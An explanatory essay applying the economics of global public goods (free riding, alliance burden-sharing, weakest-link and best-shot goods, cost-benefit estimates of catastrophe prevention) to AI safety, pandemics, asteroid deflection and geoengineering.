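# Global public goods and the case for international coordination on risks from advanced technologies

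## What makes protection from shared risks a global public good?

A global public good is a benefit that reaches people in most countries, is hard to withhold from any of them, and is not used up when one person enjoys it. Deflecting a large asteroid is one of the clearest examples. If one country used a spacecraft to nudge an asteroid off a collision course with the Earth, people everywhere would be safer, including those whose governments had paid nothing and those not yet born. The country that paid could not limit the protection to its own taxpayers, and one person's safety would not reduce anyone else's.

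Economists, philosophers and diplomats now also use the term "global public good" for protection from pandemics, biological weapons, climate change and, in the past few years, advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Such goods tend to be undersupplied when each party pursues its own interests, so states have a reason to coordinate that they lack for ordinary goods. How well this argument applies to a particular danger depends on features that the label does not specify.

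### Public goods and their neighbours

In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson described goods that people enjoy in common, where one person's consumption causes "no subtractions from any other individual's consumption". Economists now call such goods non-rival. Richard Musgrave added a second test in 1959: a good is non-excludable if nobody can stop others from enjoying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* illustrates both tests. If Bob eats a grain of rice, Sally can't eat it, but any number of people can listen to a Bruckner symphony without leaving less for others. If Bob pays for a streetlight, he can't stop Sally next door from benefiting. The two tests give four kinds of good, and Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues extend this scheme to relations between states in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*.

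| Kind of good | Rival? | Excludable? | Everyday example | International example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private good | Yes | Yes | Food | An oil reserve that crosses a border |
| Club good | No | Yes | A film in a cinema | A satellite network |
| Common-pool resource | Yes | No | Fish in a shared lake | Ocean fish stocks |
| Public good | No | No | Street lighting | A stable climate |

Goods can move between these rows. Anyone with a receiver could pick up a radio broadcast until digital technology let broadcasters exclude people. A field is a private good mainly because courts enforce the owner's right to keep others off it, since a determined trespasser can climb any fence. Kaul, Conceição and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Global Public Goods Matter Today*, conclude that publicness is in most cases a social construct, which societies decide on and later revise. They allow exceptions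 such as sunlight, which nobody could fence off. The deflected asteroid is a similar exception, but a vaccine is not, because patents, prices and export bans determine who gets it.

Non-excludability also means that nobody can opt out. Citizens disagree about how much national defence they want, yet all of them live with the level their government provides. The same is true of protection from a worldwide danger. A government that would accept more risk in exchange for faster technical progress gets the same level of risk as one that would not, so states can disagree about how much protection to have as well as how to pay for it.

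### Free riding

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* defines a free rider as someone who receives a benefit without contributing towards the cost of producing it. It illustrates the incentive to free ride with a numerical example of two people and a radio station, and the same figures can be used for two countries and an asteroid.

Suppose the deflection costs 150 and is worth 100 to each of the two countries. Its total value of 200 exceeds its cost, and if they split the cost, each gains 25. But each country does better by not paying, whatever the other does. If the other pays, a country gains 100 by holding back and only 25 by sharing the cost. If the other doesn't pay, a country that holds back gains nothing because there is no deflection, but one that pays the full cost alone loses 50. So neither pays, although both would have preferred to split the cost.

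Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. It is one form of a collective-action problem, in which each party's sensible choice leaves all of them worse off than a joint choice would. The result depends on the numbers. If the deflection were worth 200 to one of the two countries, that country would still gain after paying the whole bill, so it would have reason to act alone if it had to. Whether any real state is in that position is a factual question, and the answer may differ from one risk to the next.

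Cooperation also becomes harder as groups grow. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, while a thousand neighbours will each look for a pretext to leave the work to the rest. The economist Mancur Olson turned this observation into a general theory in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), challenging the common assumption among social scientists that groups pursue their common interests much as individuals pursue their own. He argued that in a large group, "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests" unless someone coerces them or offers each of them a separate reward for contributing, even when they all agree on the goal and how to reach it. So a declaration that every state signs in good faith may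 not change any state's incentives.

Olson made an exception for small groups, which may provide some of a public good voluntarily, though usually less than would be best for them, and with the largest members carrying a disproportionate share of the burden. It is unclear whether states count as a small group. Hume thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow but a thousand could not. The United Nations, with 193 members, resembles the larger group, but the few states that can deflect an asteroid or build the most advanced AI systems more closely resemble the smaller one.

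Within a country, the government usually solves the free-rider problem through taxation. Voters choose between everyone paying a tax and nobody paying it, so they cannot choose to let only others pay. No authority above states can tax them in this way. States willing to pay for protection also have little leverage over those that are not, because they cannot withhold the benefit from free riders without giving it up themselves. Dividing the bill fairly requires knowing how much the protection is worth to each state, but each has reason to understate this, since a state that admits it is very worried about a pandemic may be asked to pay more.

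This prediction applies to self-interested parties. Olson granted that altruistic or irrational people might still act for a common goal, but he thought this seldom mattered in practice, a judgement that can be tested.

### What "global" adds

Inge Kaul, Isabelle Grunberg and Marc Stern brought the idea into UN circles with a 1999 book for the UN Development Programme. Under their definition, a global public good benefits more than one group of countries and several population groups, preferably all. It also benefits future generations, or at least meets present needs without closing off options for later ones. Deflecting a small asteroid headed for a single known region would fail the first condition because it would mainly help the people there, whereas deflecting a large one would benefit people worldwide.

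Long and Woolley (2009), in *Global Public Goods*, call the concept of global public goods a rhetorical device more than an analytical tool. They object that UN writers apply the term to goods that are only non-rival or only non-excludable, although the two properties cause different problems. They also argue that the standard examples are public only because they are abstract. Everyone can have "health" without leaving less for others, but a surgeon cannot operate on two patients at once. "Defence" covers the whole nation until an attack, when the army has to protect some towns and leave others.

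The public-good argument is strongest for preventing a catastrophe and much weaker for coping with one. When a pandemic is prevented, everyone benefits, nobody can be excluded, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce another's. Once a pandemic has started, people need vaccine doses, hospital beds and protective equipment, which are rival and excludable, and governments compete for them. Kaul and her co-authors partly address this problem by calling the condition itself a "final" public good and the treaties, missions and services that produce it "intermediate" public goods. Long and Woolley regard that as sleight of hand, because the intermediate goods are often not public. The distinction is still useful, provided nobody assumes that the intermediate goods are public because the final one is.

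### Bostrom's argument

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2013 that reducing such risks is a global public good, which the world is therefore likely to undersupply. Lower risk benefits everyone alive and everyone who would come later, but the state that pays for it bears the full cost and receives only its own citizens' share of the benefit. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed, likewise concluded that individual nations will tend to underinvest in reducing the risk of disasters more broadly. The same reasoning applies to disasters that are not existential, such as a pandemic that killed tens of millions and then ended.

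In the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and Australian politician Andrew Leigh, he gives three reasons why the marginal social benefit of reducing extinction risk exceeds the marginal private benefit to whoever makes the effort. First, every country gains when one country does more to reduce the risk. Second, people not yet born have the most to lose from extinction, and they cannot vote, bargain or buy insurance against it. Third, developers profit more readily from dangerous capabilities than from safeguards, whose benefits spill over to rivals.

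The gap between countries is an economic problem that arises even if we assume only that governments put their own citizens first, without any view about what we owe the future. Leigh cites calculations by the economist Charles Jones in which spending 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the existential risk from AI can be worthwhile even if future generations count for nothing. The gap between generations is an ethical matter, because it exists only for someone who thinks future lives carry weight. On the total view, extinction destroys the value of every worthwhile life that would have followed. On a strict person-affecting view, it is terrible for those who die, but nobody wrongs people who never come to exist. The choice of discount rate can hide this disagreement. At 5 per cent a year, one life today outweighs 8 billion lives five hundred years from now. Bostrom's stronger claim, that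 there is a moral case for putting existential risk reduction above every other global public good, depends on the ethical argument about future lives.

Coordination among states can end free riding between countries, but it doesn't by itself correct the neglect of future generations. A world government elected by living voters could end free riding by taxing everyone. It would still answer to people alive now, and if they cared little about the twenty-third century, it would spend little on protecting it. A sceptic about duties to the future can therefore accept the whole case for coordination, while someone who cares a great deal about the future should expect even well-coordinated states to do too little.

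### Access to AI and safety from AI

In discussions of AI, the phrase "global public good" has two different meanings. In July 2026 the UN opened its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all member states, in Geneva. According to IT-Online, one of its co-chairs, the Estonian ambassador Rein Tammsaar, said that the world must "start transforming artificial intelligence into a global public good". He attached conditions about safety and human oversight, but he wanted to make the technology itself public. The UN has used the phrase in a similar way before. A list of global public goods in a 2001 UN report, which the Nautilus Institute's *What are global public goods* reproduces, includes universal access to basic education and health care.

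In Venice in 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, issued a statement asking governments to "recognize AI safety as a global public good". Gardels quotes the statement in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, including its warning of catastrophic outcomes from malicious use or loss of human control. The good in this claim is protection from harm, rather than AI itself. Gardels blurs that distinction in the same article when he praises the scientists for finding common ground on "regulating AI as a global public good", which leaves out the word "safety".

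By economists' definition, AI is currently closer to a club good. Companies charge for it and can refuse customers, and governments can restrict its export, as Blomquist and colleagues note the United States did in January 2025. Making AI widely available would take a decision to stop excluding people, the kind of decision Kaul and her co-authors had in mind, so Tammsaar's verb "transforming" is accurate. Protection from an AI catastrophe that would cross borders needs no such decision, because everyone has it once it exists. Companies and states therefore have a motive to leave the cost to others.

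Blomquist and colleagues point out that a state may keep the means of protection to itself, because some safety techniques also make AI systems more capable and sharing them would give rivals an advantage. For the same reason, the goals of access and safety can conflict, since sharing powerful systems widely may spread the capabilities that safety measures aim to contain. In the written consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments put building up their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A speaker can win approval from both sides by calling AI a global public good without saying what either should do.

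Four questions help make claims about global public goods specific: who benefits, whom the provider can exclude, who pays, and who can block the result. Deflecting a large asteroid would benefit everyone, and the provider could exclude nobody. Whichever state launched the spacecraft would pay, and hardly anyone could block the result. Wider access to AI would first benefit people who now lack it, but providers can easily exclude people. Somebody has to pay for the chips and electricity, and the few companies and governments that control the technology can block wider access by keeping it to themselves. AI safety resembles asteroid deflection in who benefits and who can be excluded. Much of its cost falls on the developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and on the governments that oversee those developers.

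On the fourth point, AI safety may be entirely unlike asteroid deflection. Deflection is what economists call a best-shot good, because one capable state is enough to provide it. But if a single careless developer could cause a worldwide disaster, AI safety would be a weakest-link good, and even the most careful state could not provide it alone.

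## Would any one state pay for it alone?

Even if states supply too little protection from shared risks, they may still supply some. In the asteroid example, a country that valued the deflection at more than its full cost had reason to pay for it alone. A state acting alone might provide anything from no protection to nearly as much as the whole world would want, depending on how much it benefits.

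### The right amount and the voluntary amount

The Samuelson condition is economists' rule for the right amount of a public good. It requires the amounts that individuals would give up for one more unit to add up to the marginal cost, the cost of producing that unit (Bergstrom, 1993, *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*). The benefits add up because everyone enjoys the same unit. If one more asteroid-tracking telescope is worth 3 to each of five countries, it is worth 15 to all of them together. They should buy it at any price below 15, but none would pay more than 3 for it alone.

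Suppose that ten equal states can buy protection at a cost of 10 per unit. When the world already has Q units, one more is worth 12 − Q to each state, so each unit is worth less than the one before. A state that considers only its own benefit wants the total to rise until 12 − Q falls to 10, which happens at Q = 2. Together, the ten states value another unit at 10 × (12 − Q), which falls to 10 at Q = 11. Acting separately, they therefore end up with less than a fifth of the protection they would choose jointly, although each is willing to pay something. It is also unclear which states would buy the two units, since any of the ten would do so if no other state did, but each would prefer that another did.

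If one state instead receives 40 per cent of the world's benefit and the other nine share the rest equally, another unit is worth 48 − 4Q to the large state, which keeps buying until Q = 9.5. The small states buy nothing, because even the first unit is worth only 8 to each of them and costs 10. The joint optimum is still 11, since the world's total benefit hasn't changed.

| Who decides | Units supplied | Total cost | Benefit to the world | Net gain |
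|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal states, each for itself | 2 | 20 | 220 | 200 |
| One state with 40% of the benefit, for itself | 9.5 | 95 | 689 | 594 |
| All states jointly | 11 | 110 | 715 | 605 |

In this example, a state with a share s of the world's benefit would supply 12 − 1/s units by itself. A state with less than a twelfth of the benefit would supply nothing, even if no other state supplied any. If 193 states shared the benefit equally, none would supply any. But adding more small states would make no difference as long as the large one kept its 40 per cent.

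Bergstrom notes that the rule holds only if taxes do not distort people's choices. Real taxes discourage some work and investment, so raising 10 usually costs a society more than 10, and the best amount of protection is then somewhat lower than the simple sum suggests.

### Large allies and small ones

In the mid-1960s the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked the economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser for an argument to persuade America's allies to pay more towards NATO. They concluded instead that the United States was getting about as much help as it should expect. Zeckhauser recalls in *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons* (2015) that this was "extremely disappointing to our superiors".

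Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, give an example similar to the unequal one above. Two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, can buy defence at the same price but value it differently. Once Big Atlantis has bought what it wants for itself, the alliance already has more than Little Atlantis would have bought on its own, so Little Atlantis buys nothing. Olson and Zeckhauser regard this as an extreme case. An ally that receives free protection is in effect richer and will usually spend part of that gain on defence, but it will still contribute less than its share.

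They tested this prediction on the 1964 defence budgets of fourteen NATO members. The United States spent 9.0 per cent of its national product on defence, Germany 5.5 per cent and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. Across the fourteen countries, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share spent on defence was 0.49, significant at the 5 per cent level in a one-tailed test. That is modest support from a small sample. Portugal, with the second-smallest economy, spent 7.7 per cent, but it was also using its forces to suppress an independence movement in Angola, a purpose its allies didn't share.

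As in the Portuguese case, states contribute more to a common good when the same spending also gives them a private benefit. Olson and Zeckhauser drew the odd conclusion that allies who distrust one another may maintain larger forces than allies who get on well. By the same logic, a government that wants a domestic vaccine industry for commercial reasons may do more for global health than one that is only public-spirited.

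Olson and Zeckhauser doubted that the large state could improve its position by threatening to stop paying, because it values the protection most and so would lose most. They also noted that the pattern can disappear during all-out war or exceptional insecurity. For example, Britain maintained its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while its American ally grew stronger.

They proposed that allies divide the cost of additional protection in proportion to its benefits. The numerical example shows why they limited this to additional protection. When the large state supplies 9.5 units for everyone, each small state gets a benefit of about 46 and pays nothing. If the ten states agreed to supply 11 units and split the whole bill in proportion to benefit, each small state would receive about 48 but pay more than 7, so it would be worse off and would refuse. If they split only the cost of the last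 1.5 units, each small state would pay 1 for an extra benefit of 1.75, and the large state would pay 6 for an extra 10.5. Everyone would gain, but the large state would still pay for the first 9.5 units alone.

Many people would call the small states' free ride in this example unfair, but it does little harm to the world's safety, because the world still obtains 98 per cent of the net gain that full cooperation would bring. When ten equal states free ride on one another, they obtain only a third of the gain from full cooperation. Which case is closer to reality depends on how much of the benefit goes to the states that could pay. For a danger that could kill anyone, no state has close to 40 per cent of the people at risk, since even Americans are only about 4 per cent of the world's population.

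### People not yet born

Two imaginary projects show how the neglect of future generations differs from free riding between countries. Project A costs 100. It brings 20 to the one state that could carry it out, and 150 to all living people together. No state will do it alone, but if states share the cost, they gain 50 overall. Project B costs 400 and also brings living people 150, but its benefits to all generations, including those now alive, total 1,000. Even perfect coordination between states would not make project B worthwhile for living people, who would pay 400 for something worth 150 to them.

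Concern for later generations, who receive 850, would have to make up the missing 250. So B goes ahead only if people now alive give those benefits at least 29 per cent of the weight they give their own.

*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, gives examples of both kinds of project. The equivalent of project A is a hypothetical programme that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over a decade. On the paper's cautious figures, this is too expensive for the United States alone, but a coalition could profitably share the bill. The equivalent of project B is a refuge, a large shelter where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation. Refuges would save few of the people alive today, but they could preserve humanity's future.

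They suggest paying for refuges out of what they call altruistic willingness to pay, the amount citizens would give to uphold their moral commitments. If Americans were willing to contribute an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on such projects. A government programme may also attract support that a charity would not, since some people will contribute only if they know others are too.

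Shulman and Thornley think relatively little would be lost if project B never happened, apart from refuges, because the most effective ways to reduce existential risk also save the lives of people now alive. They add that protective measures partly duplicate one another. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10 per cent chance of starting to spread, and a 10 per cent chance of then causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 per cent. Safer research could halve the first chance, and early detection could halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but once one is in place, adding the other removes only a quarter of a point. Spending only for the sake of future generations would therefore plausibly reduce risk by less and less. The example doesn't show how quickly the returns fall, and anyone who gives great weight to future people might still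 want to spend the money.

### Whether Americans would gain by paying alone

Shulman and Thornley's main argument concerns a package of measures that the United States could fund by itself. They ask whether the benefits to Americans alone would cover the cost. This matters for the claim that no state will pay, because if the benefits do cover the cost, an entirely self-interested American government should pay without waiting for other states.

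They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take their odds mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates for the next hundred years are 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about 17 per cent for the century, or 1.85 per cent a decade if the risk is constant. On these figures, the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

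The package would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. Most of the money would go on pandemics, for protective equipment, prototype vaccines and a network that monitors waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. Up to $10 billion would go on AI safety and governance. The package is assumed to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade.

The rest is standard American cost-benefit analysis. A catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. That amounts to 181,500 lives across 330 million people. Shulman and Thornley price these lives using the value of a statistical life, which economists calculate from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's main figure is $11.8 million, but they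 use the bottom of its range, $7 million, for a total of $1.27 trillion.

They then assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and that the whole benefit arrives at the end of the decade. Discounted at 7 per cent a year, the benefit falls to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80 per cent of it, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. Under assumptions they consider more realistic, including a reduction in risk of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

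Charles Jones, whose calculations Leigh cites, reaches a similar conclusion about AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from Covid-19, which had a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent and led Americans to give up economic activity worth nearly 4 per cent of GDP. If advanced AI carries a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone, and a life is worth $10 million, then removing the risk is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over twenty years, that is about 5 per cent of GDP a year, before accounting for how well the spending works.

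Jones builds a model to make that allowance. Its baseline case has a one-off 1 per cent chance of extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The model gives no weight to future generations. The best level of spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year. Jones then runs 10 million simulations, varying the risk between zero and 2 per cent and the other assumptions over a wide range. The best level averages 8.1 per cent of GDP and is at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs. In the remaining third it is almost always zero, typically because the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

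The baseline result is hard to reconcile with its assumptions. In the March 2025 draft, spending 15.8 per cent of GDP a year lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person. But the average American consumes $56,000 a year, and 15.8 per cent of that for ten years comes to about $88,000. The equations appear to compare ten years of spending with the loss of a single year's consumption, which makes protection look about a tenth as expensive as it is.

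If all ten years of costs are included and nothing else changes, spending is worthwhile only if the initial risk is above roughly 2.4 per cent. At a risk of 5 per cent, the best level would be about 8 per cent of GDP a year. Jones repeats in the abstract of the published chapter that spending at least 1 per cent a year is justified in most of the scenarios considered. That may well be true, but it seems to require a higher risk, or more effective spending, than his baseline assumes.

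Jones's model also has a single decision-maker who spends on everyone's behalf, so it can't show whether one country would pay while others did not. Shulman and Thornley's calculation tests this more directly. If their assumptions are right, the United States would gain from paying for a large programme entirely by itself, even though Americans are only a small part of the population it would protect, so at least one state has reason to pay. Protection would still be undersupplied, because the United States acting alone would do less than would be worthwhile for the world as a whole, as the trillion-dollar programme shows.

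### Doubts about the figures

Nobody can estimate the probability of a global catastrophe from past frequencies, because none has happened. In the lecture published by the Australian Treasury, Leigh contrasts this with house fires, which affect about one house in 300 each year and are therefore easy to insure. Surveys of experts are a weak substitute. In one survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that answers to an earlier survey were implausibly sensitive to small changes in wording.

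The reasoning behind such estimates is also disputed. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that economists such as Jones take for granted that a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals conflict with ours, would harm people, when it might have incentives to help them. A government persuaded by this could accept every step of the cost-benefit analysis and still choose to spend little.

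Shulman and Thornley reply that their argument requires only a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the risk, not an exact estimate of it. On their cautious figures, the package would break even at about 0.06 points, or one catastrophe prevented in every 1,600 worlds like ours. The size of the original risk still matters, though. To achieve the full 0.1 points, the package would have to remove about a twentieth of a risk of 1.85 per cent a decade, but more than half of a risk ten times smaller, which is much harder to believe.

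Leigh thinks uncertainty is a reason to spend more, since extinction leaves no chance to learn from a mistake. That is persuasive about the size of the possible loss, but we are just as uncertain whether a particular programme would help. Uncertainty strengthens the case for cheap precautions and for research into the risks much more than the case for spending several per cent of GDP on untested methods.

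The effect of spending is the least supported part of both calculations. Shulman and Thornley defend their figure of 0.1 percentage points by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours, and say it is plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This explains the assumption but provides little evidence for it. Jones chooses a range for the effectiveness of spending without claiming to have measured it. Under his baseline, spending a year of American GDP, about $28 trillion, would reduce risk by a quarter of a percentage point. Shulman and Thornley expect $400 billion to reduce risk by 0.1 points. Their assumed reduction per dollar is more than 20 times his, although they consider several risks and he considers only one.

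The same problem affects *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), in which Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner consider the chance that advanced AI leads to catastrophe, informally called p(doom). They calculate that even if the risk is around 1 per cent, society should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid it, and they conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But they compare a risky future with one in which the payment makes safety certain. Their estimate is therefore the value of guaranteed safety, which nobody can currently provide.

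Pandemics provide the best evidence that a single country could gain by paying for a global public good alone, because both the probability and the loss are based on experience. A disease as damaging as Covid-19 has appeared about once a century, which suggests a risk of about 1 per cent a year. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the annual risk by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth up to $32 billion a year to Americans, and the pandemic measures in the package cost less than that. The effect of the measures is still a judgement, but cutting the risk by a fifth is a modest goal.

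Discounting weakens these arguments less than it weakens arguments about the distant future. Shulman and Thornley's package would still break even at a discount rate of about 12 per cent a year, well above the rates American agencies use, because its benefits arrive within a decade. The rate matters more if the danger is further away. At 7 per cent, a benefit of $1.27 trillion in thirty years would be worth only about $167 billion today, less than the package would cost. A government that expects dangerous AI in the 2050s can therefore reasonably spend less now than one that expects it within ten years.

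### Why governments spend so little

Actual spending has been far below any of these recommendations. The United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, and Shulman and Thornley report that funding for preventing future pandemics has not risen much since. They estimate that spending on catastrophic risks from AI is less than $100 million a year, citing Ord's estimate that global spending was between $10 million and $50 million in 2020. They call the US National Science Foundation's $20 million in grants for AI safety research a promising step.

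These figures are old and leave out most of the money that governments have since given to AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks, so the present total is probably much higher. But even ten times $100 million would just match the $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley allow for AI in the American package alone, and that is far less than 1 per cent of American GDP, which is about $280 billion.

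Free riding between countries can't explain all of this gap. In the first example, ten selfish states bought too little protection, but they did buy the two units that were worth the price to each of them. If the package would benefit Americans by more than it costs, free riding explains why the United States doesn't fund the trillion-dollar programme, but not why it leaves the cheaper package unfunded, unless the government is waiting for another rich country to pay first. Either something is also going wrong within countries, or governments believe that the risks are smaller, or the remedies less effective, than these economists do.

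Covid-19 helps to separate the possible causes. Leigh points out that in early 2020 many rich countries lacked protective equipment, testing capacity and plans for a surge in patients, despite warnings from SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika. A stockpile of masks mainly protects the country that owns it, so governments had little opportunity to free ride on other countries.

Unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain the low spending either. The PREVENT Pandemics Act of 2022 included only about $2 billion in new spending on preventing the next pandemic, even though COVID-19 had already killed more than a million Americans. Congress also dropped $2.7 billion for pandemic prevention when a larger bill became the Inflation Reduction Act. Unfamiliarity is a more plausible explanation for AI, where no comparable disaster has occurred, and many officials may not believe the estimates.

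Another common explanation is that politicians think only as far as the next election. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes the view that policymakers may not plan far beyond current administrations and rarely count the value of future generations. This is a plausible assertion, not a finding. It also doesn't explain why governments pay for small reductions in the risk of death when the danger is familiar. American agencies routinely justify transport and environmental rules by the lives they will save over many years, and Shulman and Thornley argue that their package would save American lives more cheaply than many of those rules.

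Leigh offers a more specific political explanation. When prevention succeeds, nothing happens, so a government has little to show for its money, whereas everyone can see it respond to a crisis. Individual voters also have little reason to study a danger when one vote has almost no influence over it. Shulman and Thornley add that working for a safer world is itself a collective-action problem among the citizens of one country. A treaty wouldn't solve that problem, but a campaign group or a determined minister might.

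There is less evidence that governments neglect these risks because they see them as somebody else's responsibility. A finance ministry that hears AI safety described as a global public good may understandably decide to wait for an international agreement before spending its own money. Waiting would be sensible for the trillion-dollar programme, but for measures that repay their cost at home, it leaves the country's own citizens worse off, whatever other governments do.

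## Do all these risks need the same kind of cooperation?

In the numerical examples so far, a unit of protection did the same good whichever state paid for it. This fits climate change reasonably well, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. But it fits poorly for an asteroid, which a single spacecraft may be able to deflect, or an infectious disease, which can survive in one country and spread from there to all the others.

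### Totals, weakest links and best shots

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone produces. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, called this the summation rule and described two alternatives. The level of a weakest-link good depends on the smallest contribution, as the strength of a chain depends on its weakest link. The level of a best-shot good depends on the largest contribution, as when many people look for a cure and only one needs to find it.

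Suppose three states contribute 9, 5 and 1 units of effort. The table shows the protection all three receive and what happens if one of them adds a unit.

| Type of good | Protection now | The state at 9 adds one | The state at 5 adds one | The state at 1 adds one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 15 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Weakest link | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Best shot | 9 | 10 | 9 | 9 |

With a summation good, a donor who can pay for one more unit should fund the state that can supply it most cheaply. With a weakest-link good, the donor should fund the state that contributes 1, even if effort there costs several times as much. At present, 12 of the 15 units have no effect. Four more units from the weakest state would raise everyone's protection to 5, after which the two lower states would have to increase their contributions together to raise it further. With a best-shot good, the donor should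 fund the largest contributor, because the weakest state would have to add nine units to raise protection by one.

The last two answers are politically awkward. Paying the leader often means subsidising the richest state, while paying the laggard rewards a state for having done little and gives any state that expects such payments a reason to stay at 1.

The temptation to free ride also differs. Hirshleifer showed that undersupply tends to be milder for weakest-link goods than for summation goods, and worse for best-shot goods. In the earlier example, where contributions added up, the ten equal states jointly wanted 11 units but bought only 2. Suppose instead that each state guards its own link at a cost of 1 per unit, so a unit of protection still costs them 10 in total. A state that expects the other nine to reach 11 will also go to 11, since each unit up to that point is worth at least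 1 to it. It cannot leave the work to the others, because its own protection falls by one unit for every unit it leaves out on its link.

But a state that expects the others to stop at 3 will also stop at 3, because anything more would be wasted. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each player does best by cooperating if it can rely on the others to cooperate. The states therefore need to convince each other that they will cooperate, and this matters more than punishing those that don't.

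In laboratory tests reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989), people behaved as the theory predicts under all three rules. The players moved one after another, but governments often have to act without knowing what other governments have done.

The favourable result for weakest-link goods also assumes that all states want similar levels of protection and can afford them. If one state cares little about the danger, every state gets its low level of protection. The economist Scott Barrett describes a further problem in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). He treats defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link good, because a pathogen released in any country would endanger all the others. A government gets only a fraction of the benefit of its own prevention and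 cannot count on prevention elsewhere, so he expects it to spend less on stopping attacks and more on limiting the damage at home, for example by stockpiling vaccines.

### When the good is restraint

Some protection consists of not doing something, which Barrett calls "mutual restraint" and discusses in its own chapter of *Why Cooperate?* (2007). A blog post by the research group AI Impacts (2016) reproduces his table of examples, which include not using nuclear weapons and banning nuclear tests.

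The problem arises when several states can do something dangerous, each would gain an advantage by doing it, especially if the others held back, and one state that goes ahead can destroy the benefit of everyone else's restraint. Barrett's table lists no need for shared financing here, because nobody has to build anything, but it lists enforcement as difficult. Although a rich country can pay for a poor one's vaccination campaign, it cannot refrain from a nuclear test on another country's behalf.

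Some forms of restraint are less fragile. Barrett's 2006 chapter also describes the phasing out of chemicals that damage the ozone layer as restraint, although it is a summation good. A country that cheats a little on those chemicals does a little damage, whereas a single use of a nuclear weapon could end a taboo that has lasted since 1945. An agreement on nuclear weapons may therefore not be able to tolerate the few small holdouts that an agreement on ozone can.

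In a review of *Why Cooperate?*, the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly (2009) argues that Barrett stretches the idea of a public good too far when he applies it to bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement. Many people have no opinion about these practices and some want them, so a ban doesn't clearly benefit everyone. The same objection applies to a general slowdown in AI development. Almost everybody would be better off without an AI catastrophe, but a slowdown is a public good only for those who think the risks it avoids outweigh the benefits it delays.

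#### The free driver

A state may also supply too much of something that affects everyone. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) gives the example of cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo did this naturally, lowering the average surface temperature by about 0.5°C for a year or two. Doing it deliberately might cost around $8 billion a year, which a determined country with a medium-sized economy could afford, but it could change regional weather and damage the ozone layer.

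Cooling the planet is so cheap that the expense deters no state. The state that wants the most cooling can provide it, and the others cannot opt out. Weitzman calls that state a free driver. If three states want 9, 5 and 1 units of cooling, the world gets 9. The largest contribution determines the outcome, as with a best-shot good, but the other two states may regard the result as harm.

Weitzman's proposed remedy is to require more than a simple majority vote for any increase in cooling. Suppose that each unit of cooling above a state's preferred level does it three times as much harm as each unit below. An increase then does more good than harm only if more than three-quarters of the states want it. With three states, all of them must agree, so the level stops at 1. The total loss is 12, because this level is 4 and 8 units below what the other two states prefer. If the free driver decides,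 the loss is 36.

Weitzman notes that such a vote avoids the hardest question in climate negotiations, how to divide the costs. He also calls the paper exploratory, and his result depends on strong assumptions. The free driver would still be able to act, and a government that believes its country is in peril may ignore the vote.
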